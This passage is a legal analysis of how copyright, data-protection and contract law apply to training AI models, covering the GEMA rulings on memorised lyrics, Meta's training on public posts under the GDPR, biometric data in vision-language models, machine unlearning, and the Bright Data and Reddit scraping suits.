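GEMA, the German music collecting society, did claim that the model stored its members' works. Its case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 11 November 2025) records that all nine had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song, without web search, and it returned altered versions.

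The court inferred from this that the lyrics were in the model. They were too long and complex for coincidence, according to Conventus Law. Under German law, a reproduction needs a physical form from which someone can make the work perceptible, at least indirectly. The court found that the model's parameters were such a form. GEMA didn't have to identify which parameters held the text of "Atemlos", because a work spread across many parameters is still fixed in them.

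Some of GEMA's tests used custom versions of the chatbot, which GEMA's lawyers had instructed to act as an expert who knew every song lyric. Such an instruction doesn't contain the lyrics, though OpenAI could argue that it led the chatbot towards them. The court held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs because the prompts were so simple.

The headnote places training outside the German data-mining exception, which may state the ruling too broadly. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) gives a narrower account of a later case about the music generator Suno, in which the same judges followed their earlier reasoning. According to that account, the exception covers copies that the analysis needs, but not keeping whole works in the model's parameters. If that is right, someone who trains a VLM that memorises nothing could still rely on the exception.

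If the judgment stands, OpenAI must stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026). The case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described it as still under appeal in August 2026. The appeal could lead to a referral to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

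### Do the rulings conflict?

The Munich court and the court in Getty had different evidence before them, so The Freelance goes too far in describing the Munich court's view of memorisation as a direct contradiction of the Getty ruling. Smith had an expert report, quoted in Creative Bloq's *Is the Getty vs Stability AI ruling the final blow to artists?*, which said that models of this type learn statistics about patterns instead of storing their training data. Getty didn't dispute that the weights held no copies. The Munich court had evidence that the model had output the lyrics.

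Both findings could easily be correct. The Munich judgment notes that a model may repeat a text because the text appeared on many websites and therefore many times in the training data. Famous lyrics do appear on many websites, while a typical agency photograph probably appears on far fewer. The legal tests are also compatible. Smith required the article to have contained a copy at some point, and the Munich court found that the models contained copies. Mondaq's *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI* concludes that offering a model in the UK could be secondary infringement if someone showed that it stored protected images.

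Courts may still disagree about what counts as storing a work. Suno argued that its weights reflected only general statistical patterns, which is close to what Smith accepted from Stability. Suno lost in July 2026, when the Munich judges compared its model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original. A British court that saw a model repeat a work on request would have to decide whether that output is enough to show that the model contains a copy, or whether the owner must find the copy inside the weights. The Munich inference seems sound for long works, because if a model produces several verses without looking anything up, the information was in the model.

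The JPEG comparison is less convincing, because a JPEG shows its image every time it is opened. GEMA needed between four and 176 identical prompts per song to get its evidence from Suno's model, according to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). Although the songs were in the model, the court dismissed part of the claim because it wasn't satisfied that the public could access them whenever it chose.

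### Can a model that writes only text contain a photograph?

Neither court had to consider a VLM. Under the Munich test, Weil would need to show that someone can make his photograph perceptible again from the weights.

Suppose Weil asks a fine-tuned VLM about his portrait of Anna Berg without showing it, and the answer mentions a cello, a dark dress and a red curtain. The model has evidently retained some information about the portrait, but copyright protects the way Weil framed and lit the scene, and the answer describes neither. If the model names Berg when shown the portrait, that is even weaker evidence of copying, because recognising her requires only a few features of her face. Ordinary use of a VLM is therefore unlikely to produce evidence that it contains a photograph.

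A specialist might instead try to reconstruct the picture from the weights. If that produced a recognisable portrait, the picture might count as "indirectly" perceptible, although both Munich rulings relied on prompts that anyone could type.

One of the reasons for thinking that Stable Diffusion stores no pictures is weaker for a small fine-tuned model. Terabytes of training data can't fit into gigabytes of weights. Rao's fine-tuning runs trained about 74 megabytes of weights, and the set of concrete photographs had 18 pictures:

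$$74 / 18 \approx 4.1 \text{ megabytes per photograph}$$

That is enough room for a good JPEG of each, but it doesn't prove that the model stores them. The training loss rewards only producing the right words, so it doesn't push a model to keep details of a picture that don't help it produce those words. A model is unlikely to keep enough of Weil's portrait for anybody to recognise it as his.

### Memorised captions

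Captions are much more exposed, because the fine-tuner trains the model to produce exactly those words. If the average loss per token is *L* and a caption has *m* tokens, the chance that the model writes it out exactly when it samples normally is

$$p = e^{-mL}$$

A 30-token caption with an average loss of 0.02 has a 55% chance of being reproduced in full. At a loss of 0.1 the chance is 5%, or about once in 20 attempts. At 0.2 it is 0.25%, but someone who tried 176 times, as GEMA did with one song, would have a 35% chance of getting the caption at least once. Anyone who has downloaded the model can also turn off the randomness, so that it always picks the most likely token. It then reproduces the whole caption whenever every correct token has a probability above one half.

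Small fine-tuning sets make such low losses quite likely. The loss on Rao's weld X-rays fell almost to zero, and the model in the DP2-VL tests sometimes repeated details from its training captions. Neither experiment measured how many captions the model would repeat word for word, so the evidence for verbatim copying is indirect, though still better than the evidence for stored pictures.

Weil's best test would be to show the model his portrait and ask for a caption. If it answers "Anna Berg rehearsing Elgar. Photo: Jonas Weil. Not for AI training", it can't have got those words from the pixels. He should also ask the base model, which may have learned the caption before the fine-tuning.

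Weil would also need a caption that copyright protects. "Anna Berg rehearsing Elgar" is short and factual, and a model that can name her and recognise a rehearsal could produce it without having stored it. The Munich court could rule out coincidence because song lyrics are long. A picture agency whose staff write three-sentence captions has a better case than Weil. The claim would fail if the captions had been replaced with new ones before training.

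The credit line may also be useful to an agency in another way. If thousands of training captions end with the agency's name, the model may learn to add it to captions for pictures the agency never handled. That resembles Getty's watermark complaint, the only part of its case that partly succeeded.

### Trained abroad, offered in the UK or Germany

Suppose a company in Texas scrapes an agency's pictures and captions, fine-tunes a VLM on American servers and looks for customers in Europe. The table applies the current rulings to this example, though both sides' appeals are undecided.

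| How the company offers the model | Weights hold no copy | Weights hold protected captions |
|---|---|---|
| UK customers download it | No infringement, unless Getty wins its appeal | Probably secondary infringement, if the company knew or had reason to believe it |
| UK customers use it on a server abroad | No infringement by importing | Still no import, though the outputs may infringe |
| It runs on a German server | No copy in Germany | Reproduction in Germany |
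| German customers use it on a server abroad | No basis in the Munich rulings | Offering it and showing its outputs may infringe |

The company could avoid the British import rule by keeping the weights on its own server. As Carpmaels & Ransford explain, Smith found that using Stable Diffusion remotely didn't bring it into the UK. If customers download the model, a letter from the agency with examples of repeated captions would make it hard for the company to say it had no reason to believe anything was wrong.

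In Germany, where a model was trained matters less if its weights contain a copy, because storing those weights on a German server is a new reproduction. Suno had trained its models in the United States, but the court still banned it from offering them in Germany. The court also rejected Suno's argument from the EU AI Act, because complying with the Act's copyright and transparency duties doesn't excuse an infringement.

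The Munich judges went further and ruled on the American training itself. They applied US law, found that all four fair-use factors went against Suno, and ordered it to stop copying the songs for training in the United States. They distinguished Bartz and Kadrey because the owners in those cases hadn't shown outputs that closely copied their books. The judgment isn't final, and a court in California might weigh the factors differently. A German order may also have little effect on servers there.

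Weil couldn't use this route on his own, because the court took jurisdiction over the US training under a German rule that lets collecting societies bring all their claims against one infringer in a single court. A society that represents photographers might be able to do the same if it held the necessary rights. Weil could sue in Germany over a copy on a German server, but would probably have to sue in the United States over the training.

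A fine-tuner may also infringe copyright by copying a base model that has memorised protected works. Suppose a small firm in Cologne downloads an open VLM that has memorised a song's lyrics and adapts it to inspect welds. On the Munich court's reasoning, the firm has copied the lyrics onto its own server, even though it scraped nothing and its customers use the model only for welds. German law requires fault for damages but not for an injunction. The firm could test whether the model has memorised famous texts, but it has no practical way to test for every caption in the base model's training data.

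## Meta's use of public posts: data-protection law and pictures of people

Anna Berg has no copyright in her portrait, so any say she has in its use comes from data-protection law, which in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When Meta began training its AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in May 2025, it relied on a legal ground that doesn't require consent, and a court in Cologne refused to stop the training.

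### The application in Cologne

Meta announced on 14 April 2025 that it would train on what adults had posted publicly, including profile pictures, comments, and photos and videos with their metadata. Pesch (2025) points out in *AI hot mess* that the plan covered pictures as well as text because Meta's Llama models accept both. Meta's objection form lists "photos and their captions", the image-text pairs that a VLM trains on.

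The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied for an injunction on 12 May. The Higher Regional Court dismissed the application on 23 May, four days before training was due to start. The association has published the judgment (case 15 UKl 2/25). Because the proceedings were urgent, Meta only had to show that its account was more likely than not to be true, and the judges could not refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

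The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. The court held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one unstructured dataset didn't combine them in the Act's sense, because Meta wasn't linking one person's posts on the two services.

### Legitimate interest in three steps

Meta relied on "legitimate interest", under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024), the European board of national data-protection authorities, explained how this ground applies to AI models. The Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead regulator, had asked for the opinion after reviewing Meta's plans. A developer has to pass three steps:

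1. The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative.
2. The developer needs the data, and no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the developer's interest.

Meta passed the first step easily. It wanted to offer an assistant adapted to regional habits, and a commercial interest can be legitimate.

On the second step, the association suggested that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only users' conversations with its chatbot. It also argued that Meta had to justify every item. The court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative and refused to set a standard that no developer could meet.

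The third step depends mainly on what people could reasonably expect and how much the processing affects them. The court held that users had to expect AI training from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement, even though Meta then postponed the plan. It found no such expectation for older posts, but thought the option to object protected users well enough. It also gave weight to the EU's aim, stated in the AI Act, of leading the world in trustworthy AI. This use of the Act is questionable because, as the court noted, the Act does not affect the GDPR.

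The court considered the effect on individuals fairly small because the posts were already public and searchable, and Meta removed some identifying details. A fact that appears only once in a huge dataset also tends to get lost unless the developer trains on it repeatedly. Small fine-tuners can't use that last argument, because they train on a few pictures many times.

### The objection form and other people's accounts

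Users could keep their posts out of the training set by making them private or filling in an objection form. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists improvements Meta made after the regulator's recommendations, including an easier form that works inside the apps. The court found the form uncomplicated and the notice period of about six weeks sufficient, but Pesch writes that Meta hid the form so well that media outlets published instructions for finding it. An objection stops only future training.

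In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, Barczentewicz defends Meta, arguing that its unconditional opt-out, open to users and non-users, goes beyond what the GDPR expressly requires. This is a fair point about a person's own posts, because Article 21 lets a company refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds, and Meta said it would not refuse any.

The form doesn't cover pictures in somebody else's account. If a colleague posts a photo of the orchestra's summer party, the court accepted that only the colleague can keep it out of the training set, whether or not Berg uses Facebook. Schools, kindergartens and companies can't object for their accounts, so a child's photo on a kindergarten's public page stays in unless the kindergarten takes it down or hides it. The court allowed the training anyway because it considered the overall intrusion slight. That may be right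 for a general model trained on billions of posts, but it doesn't help people who had no choice about the use of their pictures.

### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data that reveal matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. Data count as revealing such information if someone could infer it from them, so a photo of a man in a wheelchair may qualify. Under the Court of Justice's case law, the ban covers a whole dataset if the developer collects it in one go and it contains even one sensitive item.

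The Cologne court accepted that Meta's dataset was certain to contain data covered by Article 9. One exception, for information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, protected Meta for what users had posted about themselves but not for what they had posted about others. Read literally, Article 9 therefore prohibited the training.

The Cologne court avoided this result by comparing Meta to a search engine. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that a search engine has to examine sensitive data in its results only when the person concerned asks. The Cologne judges applied the same idea to AI training that doesn't target sensitive data, reasoning that lawmakers who wanted Europe to lead in AI can't have meant to make large-scale training impossible.

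The comparison with search engines is weak on removal. A search engine can drop a link within minutes of a request, whereas the court acknowledged that data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent. Germany's federal data-protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, while Freshfields (2025) found it convincing. A literal reading of Article 9 would outlaw nearly every large collection of web photos, but that is a better reason for lawmakers to change the article than for a court to interpret it narrowly.

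### After the ruling

Meta began training on 27 May 2025. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, had planned to use emergency powers against it but decided not to after the ruling. He told Computer Weekly that he expected the European Court of Justice to decide the matter eventually. A second German application, by a Dutch foundation, failed in August 2025 because the court in Schleswig-Holstein saw no urgency.

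Pesch criticises the Cologne judges for giving too much weight to a one-page statement that the Irish regulator published the night before the hearing. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side, say the court also reversed the views it had expressed there.

The privacy group noyb complained about Meta's plans in June 2024. It lists a decision by the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, on 16 March 2026 and marks the case as lost. The regulator is also investigating X over the use of Europeans' posts to train generative AI, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

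New legislation may settle part of the dispute. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR. Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that a new article would expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interest when they build and run AI. The article refers to Article 6(1)(f), so the balancing test would presumably remain. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also wants to keep the current definition of personal data.

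noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. A legal opinion for Germany's consumer federation, the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband's *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“*, objects that the proposed AI rule adapts the Cologne court's reasoning and weakens the necessity requirement. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and in early October its political groups were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

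### When the model itself contains personal data

The GDPR applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. In 2024 the Hamburg commissioner said that large language models don't contain any, but according to Pesch, the commissioner abandoned that view at the Cologne hearing. The EDPB wants authorities to decide case by case. Under its test, as summarised in SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people in its training data or extract their data through queries. If a model is designed to answer questions about specific people in its training data, the EDPB treats it as containing personal data.

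A VLM that names Berg when given a photo of her face clearly falls into that group. One fine-tuned to find faulty welds probably doesn't, even if an engineer's hand appears in some of the training pictures. Its base model may still contain personal data, however.

The opinion also distinguishes three situations in which the training was unlawful. If the developer uses a model that still contains the data, authorities have to examine how far the original breach makes that use unlawful too. If another company takes over the model, it should make an appropriate check of how the developer trained it. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, though authorities can still penalise the training. Authorities can also order the developer to delete a dataset or, if no milder measure works, the model itself.

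For someone who downloads an open VLM, an appropriate check could reasonably include reading the model's documentation and looking for rulings against its developer, but it can't require auditing billions of pictures. If the model is advertised as recognising the members of a particular orchestra, a fine-tuner should ask for the musicians' consent forms.

### When a photo becomes biometric data

Article 9 also covers biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely. Under the GDPR's definition, biometric data must result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical characteristics and must allow or confirm their unique identification. An ordinary photograph therefore isn't biometric data merely because it shows a face.

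Suppose two people download the same 500 photos of an orchestra's concerts. One fine-tunes a VLM to describe clothing, and the other fine-tunes one to name the musicians. Both models' encoders turn every face into vectors, so both cases involve technical processing.

| | Clothing model | Naming model |
|---|---|---|
| Target answer | "A long dark dress" | "Anna Berg" |
| Are the photos personal data? | Yes, if people are recognisable | Yes |
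| Biometric data under Article 9? | Probably not | Very probably |
| Could the fine-tuner blur the faces? | Yes | No |
| Is legitimate interest enough? | Possibly | No, an Article 9 exception is needed too |

The clothing model's vectors might well contain enough detail to tell two musicians apart. But Article 9 covers biometric data only when it is used to identify somebody, which this fine-tuner is not doing. The necessity test is still a problem, because a model can learn to describe dresses from pictures with blurred faces. If the training text mentions a headscarf, the fine-tuner may also be processing sensitive information about religion.

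The naming model is harder to classify than a conventional face recogniser, which stores a vector for each person and compares new faces with it. A fine-tuned VLM stores no such vector, because the link between face and name is spread over many weights. It might also have learned to associate Berg's name with her cello rather than her face. But if it names her in new photos without the cello, and doesn't give her name to similar-looking women, it is using her physical features to identify her. How the weights store those features shouldn't matter legally. No European court appears to have decided this for a VLM.

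In its guidelines on police face recognition, the EDPB said that publishing a photograph doesn't make public the biometric data that software can extract from it. That reasoning would count against a fine-tuner who argued that Berg made her face public by posting concert photos. The realistic exception is explicit consent, and a fine-tuner could ask 80 musicians for it.

### Clearview and scrapers with no relation to the people pictured

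European authorities have fined Clearview AI for building a face-recognition database from scraped photos of people it had no relationship with. France, Italy and Greece each imposed a €20 million fine in 2022, and the Netherlands imposed one of €30.5 million in 2024. The French authority held that legitimate interest couldn't justify the database, because people who post a photo don't expect a stranger to add it to a face-recognition system. The Dutch authority also relied on the ban on processing biometric data.

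Clearview has argued that European law does not apply to it. In October 2025 a British appeal tribunal rejected its jurisdiction argument under the UK's version of the GDPR and sent the case back to a lower tribunal. A fine is difficult to collect from a company with no office or customers in Europe, and enforcing the law against an anonymous fine-tuner abroad would be even harder.

The Cologne ruling helps scrapers less than its outcome suggests. Meta could notify its users, offer them a form for objecting and leave out private posts. The court remarked that scraping the web would intrude much more on people's rights because these safeguards wouldn't apply. It also did not accept that AI companies' habit of scraping determines what people should expect, although it thought that users of the open web might have had to expect scraping after ChatGPT appeared.

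A scraper must also normally tell people that it holds their data. It can argue that this would take disproportionate effort if it has a billion pictures, but that argument isn't very convincing when it has the names and photos of 80 musicians.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has separately banned AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping. The ban is aimed at companies like Clearview. It probably doesn't apply to the person who threatens Berg most directly, a fine-tuner who picks out one orchestra, because that person is targeting particular people.

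### The exemption for personal activity

The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals' purely personal or household activities. If Berg's brother fine-tunes a VLM on his own computer to sort the family album, he needs no legal ground and no form. The exemption ends if he uploads the model for anyone to download. In its 2003 Lindqvist ruling, the Court of Justice held that publishing information about people on the open internet isn't a household activity.

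A stranger who scrapes Berg's photos and uses the finished model only at home is a more troubling case. He could argue that his interest is purely personal. But the Court held in 2014 that the exemption didn't cover a home security camera filming the street, because it was directed outwards from the owner's private sphere. Collecting a stranger's pictures from the web also reaches well outside one's household, so a court might refuse the exemption here too. The question is open, and Berg might have a better chance under the law on stalking or harassment.

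### What Berg can ask for

Berg can object to processing based on legitimate interest, and the fine-tuner must then stop unless it has compelling grounds. She can demand erasure if her objection succeeds or if the processing never had a legal ground. A Bavarian appeal judgment on Meta's tracking tools, published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), confirms the right to erasure for unlawfully processed data but gives no right to have the data anonymised instead.

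Complaining to a data-protection authority is free, and she doesn't have to prove what is on the fine-tuner's disk, because the authority can investigate. But it can take a long time. In noyb's case, the decision came more than 21 months after the complaint.

Damages are usually small. In October 2026 a Munich court ordered Meta to pay two users €100 each over a data leak, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gigantisches Datenleck* (2026). Claims of that size are worth pursuing only in large numbers. Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026) report that the Court of Justice is considering whether people may assign GDPR claims to a debt-collection company that sues for them (C-323/26). A model that lets anyone with a photo identify a private person could justify a larger award than a leaked phone number, but Berg would have to prove the harm.

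### Can erasure reach the weights?

If the weights contain Berg's data, her right to erasure should extend to them. The surest way to erase the data is still to retrain the model without her photos, but developers of large base models resist this because of the cost. Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave deleted data out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade.

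A small fine-tuner can't use that excuse. With LoRA, deleting the added matrices removes everything the model learned from fine-tuning. Repeating a run as short as Rao's without one person's pictures would cost about 32 cents, so repeating it for each of forty separate removal requests would cost about $13.

Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model. A common approach uses two sets of examples, those the model should forget and those it should retain:

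$$\min_{\theta}\ -\,\ell(\theta;\ \text{forget}) + \lambda\,\ell(\theta;\ \text{retain})$$

Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on Berg's photos, which makes "Anna Berg" an unlikely answer. The second term limits the damage to everything else, and *λ* sets that term's weight. But the model can raise the loss on her photos by learning not to print her name while still recognising her face. Similarly, in ordinary fine-tuning it can lower the loss by learning to recognise the curtain.

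Tests on VLMs suggest that this happens. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024) describes an experiment that resembles Berg's case. The researchers fine-tuned VLMs on 400 synthetic faces with invented private details, then tried to make them forget some of those people. All four methods they tested either forgot too little or damaged the model's other abilities. The 2026 robustness study of VLM unlearning also suggests that this happens, because it found that suppression could depend on the prompt.

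Even compressing a model can bring back information it had unlearned. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested text models after unlearning designed to preserve their usefulness. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after the researchers compressed each weight to four bits. People routinely compress open models this way to run them on small computers.

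These failures matter legally because the EDPB's test depends on what someone could extract by means they are reasonably likely to use. A model that gives Berg's name after a reworded question or routine compression hasn't become anonymous. Current unlearning methods are therefore a poor substitute for retraining a small model. For a large model, an authority may have to choose between accepting imperfect suppression and ordering the deletion of a model that millions of people use. Neither option affects the copies of an open model that others have already downloaded.

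### Illinois and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR. Its strongest protection for faces is a 2008 Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry. The Act excludes photographs, but several courts have applied it to face templates that software computes from them. In Zellmer v Meta (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Act doesn't cover "face signatures" that can't identify anyone. On that reasoning, the Act probably wouldn't cover the clothing model, but it might cover the naming model.

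People can sue under the Act without showing financial loss and claim $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. An August 2024 amendment limits each person to one award for repeated collection by the same method. Eighty musicians could still claim at least $80,000 in total, compared with €8,000 at the Munich rate.

The main obstacle is that the events must have taken place primarily in Illinois. Two Illinois residents whose Flickr photos ended up in an IBM face dataset sued Microsoft and Amazon for downloading it, and lost in 2022 for that reason. Clearview, however, settled a national class action based largely on the Act. The deal, which a judge approved in March 2025, gives the class a 23% stake in the company's value instead of a fixed sum.

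The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can go further and have a company destroy its models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage app that had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face data it had taken without consent and any algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the company to delete face-recognition models built from customers' images.

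FTC orders bind only the companies they name, and Berg couldn't apply for one. The Everalbum order runs until 2041 unless the Commission changes it. The current administration is less keen on such measures. In July 2025 the White House called for a review of past FTC orders that burden AI innovation, and that December the Commission cancelled its order against the writing assistant Rytr, though that order hadn't involved deleting a model. Scrapers are also harder to pursue than Everalbum. Everalbum had broken promises to its own users, but a scraper has usually promised nothing to the people in the pictures, so the FTC would have to show that the copying itself was unfair.

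## Terms of use and access barriers: the Bright Data rulings and the suits that followed

Many websites forbid scraping in their terms of use. An operator can sue a scraper for breaking those terms even where copyright and data-protection law allow the copying, but only if the scraper agreed to the terms. In 2024 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled against Meta and X on such claims. Both companies had sued Bright Data, which sells data it scrapes from websites and tools that let customers scrape for themselves.

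### Clicked agreements and footer notices

In a click-wrap agreement, the visitor ticks a box or presses a button to accept the terms, usually when opening an account. US courts normally enforce these agreements, even if the visitor did not read the terms. In a browse-wrap agreement, the site links to its terms, often in the footer, and treats use of the site as agreement. Browse-wrap terms bind visitors only if they knew about them or could hardly have missed them. In a 2014 case against the bookseller Barnes & Noble, a federal appeals court held that a visible link close to the checkout button was not enough by itself to give users notice of the terms.

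A script that requests image files never displays the footer that links to a site's terms. The person who wrote the script may still know the terms, especially if the site's operator has sent a letter demanding that the scraping stop. Such a letter costs little, but the operator has to know whom to send it to.

Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta v. Bright Data Ruling Has Important Implications for Webscraping Activities* explains that Bright Data accepted Facebook's and Instagram's terms when it opened company accounts there. Judge Edward Chen still ruled for Bright Data in January 2024. He held that Meta's terms did not apply to scraping public pages while logged off, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scraping Public Data*. Courthouse News reports that Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta's claim failed despite a clause, discussed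 by Quinn Emanuel, that purported to ban scraping forever.

Chen was interpreting Meta's wording, so another platform can write broader terms, but it would have to show that a scraper who never logged in had agreed to them. If Anna Berg shares an album only with logged-in members, anyone who saves it has at least clicked to accept the platform's terms, while someone who copies her public profile picture may not have.

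### How copyright law displaced X's contract claim

X's terms are written to cover everyone who views the site. They ban scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without written consent, as quoted in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). X argued that Bright Data had accepted the terms by using the site and by registering an account in 2016. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case in May 2024. The claim about access to X's servers failed because X hadn't properly alleged any damage, and the claim about copying users' posts failed because copyright law displaced it.

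Federal law in the United States overrides state law, including contract law, when the two conflict. One section of the Copyright Act expressly displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Alsup relied on a broader principle, that state law may not obstruct the purposes of a federal statute. His argument has five steps:

1. Users own what they post. X takes a non-exclusive licence, which allows it to show the posts but gives it no right to stop others from copying them.
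2. X claims that right through its terms. Because everyone who uses the site supposedly agrees to them, they work much like a copyright in other people's posts.
3. This interferes with the users' own right to decide who may copy their work.
4. It also takes away other people's right to make fair use of the posts.
5. Finally, it restricts facts and figures that copyright law leaves free for everyone, so enforcing the terms would obstruct the Act in three ways.

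Alsup was also unimpressed by X's motives. X sells access to the same data, and he wrote that it was "happy to allow the extraction and copying of X users' content" if it got paid. X also avoids some of the legal burdens of ownership by not owning the posts.

The argument is persuasive when applied to a photographer. Suppose Jonas Weil posts a concert picture on X and would gladly let a music school train on it. The school would still need X's consent to scrape it. If he objects to training, X can license the picture to a developer anyway, because its terms allow sublicensing. X's ban on scraping doesn't give Weil control in either case.

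### Objections to the ruling, and what X did next

The usual objection is that a contract binds only those who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. A federal appeals court in Chicago relied on this distinction in 1996, when it enforced a software licence that restricted the use of uncopyrightable telephone listings. The distinction is sound for a contract negotiated between two companies, but much weaker when a platform treats every visitor as a party to its terms.

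A narrower criticism, published on JD Supra, is that copyright does not cover facts such as user names and likes, so it is unclear why copyright law should displace a contract about them. Alsup addressed this point in a second order in November 2024, reasoning that copyright law can displace contracts even over material it does not protect, because Congress deliberately left that material free to use.

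A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024), defends Alsup's approach. Most courts ask whether a contract claim looks like a copyright claim. The post argues that they should ask whether the contract undermines copyright policy, and notes that very few have done so. Alsup is a trial judge, so other judges don't have to follow his ruling.

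The November order also shows that a platform can still sue over access. After X added new allegations about its servers, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the access claims proceed but again rejected those about copying. X alleged that scrapers make up 3 to 5% of its traffic overall, but 10 to 20% at some moments and 99% of requests in some parts of the site, and that it spends more than $100 million a year on extra capacity as a result. It also alleged that Bright Data used fake accounts and millions of rotating network addresses to get round its limits.

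Alsup explained the difference using an example of two historians. If the second takes quotations and facts from the first one's manuscript, the first may be able to sue over how the second got the manuscript, but not over the copying of material the first doesn't own.

This gives platforms a claim against industrial scrapers and very little against small fine-tuners. Saving 25 portraits puts no measurable load on a server.

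### Why the photographer usually can't sue

The contract is between the platform and the scraper, so the platform decides whether to enforce it. Weil could try to argue that the ban on scraping was meant to benefit him, but many platforms' terms rule out such claims by third parties. A platform may also prefer a licensing deal to a lawsuit.

Weil can set contract terms on his own website. He would do best to show previews openly and put the full-size files behind a button that visitors press to accept his terms. Alsup's reasoning would probably be less of an obstacle for him than it was for X, because Weil owns the pictures and already has the right to stop others from copying them. But he couldn't count on using his terms to forbid fair use, because that would still conflict with copyright law.

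### Reddit's suits

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for scraping its users' posts to train Claude. It made five claims under state law, including breach of contract and trespass to its servers, but did not claim copyright infringement. Reddit's users own their posts, and a lawyer says in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* that copyright claims are "harder to prove".

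Anthropic moved Reddit's lawsuit to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court in March 2026. She wrote that none of the claims "seeks to vindicate rights equivalent to those protected by copyright", in a tentative ruling quoted in MLex's *Reddit scraping suit against Anthropic belongs in state court* (2026). *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement and cited more than 100,000 alleged visits by its bots. No trial has yet tested those allegations.

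Crowell & Moring expects other plaintiffs to bring similar claims in state courts (*Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not*, 2026). Thompson's ruling doesn't necessarily contradict Alsup's. To decide which court should hear the case, Thompson asked whether the claims were equivalent to copyright claims. Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct copyright law, which Anthropic can still argue as a defence. It did so in San Francisco on 12 August 2026, when the two sides spent nearly two hours before Judge Harold Kahn arguing over whether copyright law displaces Reddit's claims (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026).

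In October 2025 Reddit also sued the AI search company Perplexity and several scraping companies, including SerpApi, in New York. Reddit alleges that they took its posts from Google's results pages by getting past SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking bots. Reddit (2025) says Perplexity cited it forty times as often after being told to stop. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026), Perplexity replied that buying scraped data breaks no law and mocked the "daisy chain" of steps between it and the alleged wrongdoing.

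Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed the main claims in July 2026, but these rest on the law against bypassing technical barriers. Mealey's *Judge* (2026) reports that he dismissed the state-law claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment because copyright law displaces them. Four months earlier, Thompson had found that copyright law did not displace an unjust enrichment claim by the same company, so a platform's chances depend a good deal on the court.

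Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) describes the New York suit as a threat to the open web. The worry is reasonable, because Reddit is suing over posts it doesn't own and a barrier Google built. A win for Reddit would strengthen large platforms' control over public pages without giving the people who wrote the posts any say.

### Ryanair and Article 7: contracts in the EU

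European law also allows contracts to restrict scraping. The Dutch company PR Aviation ran a price-comparison site that took flight data from Ryanair's website. To access the data, it had ticked a box accepting terms that forbade automated extraction for commercial purposes. PR Aviation relied on the EU's Database Directive, which gives lawful users of a database certain rights that no contract can remove.

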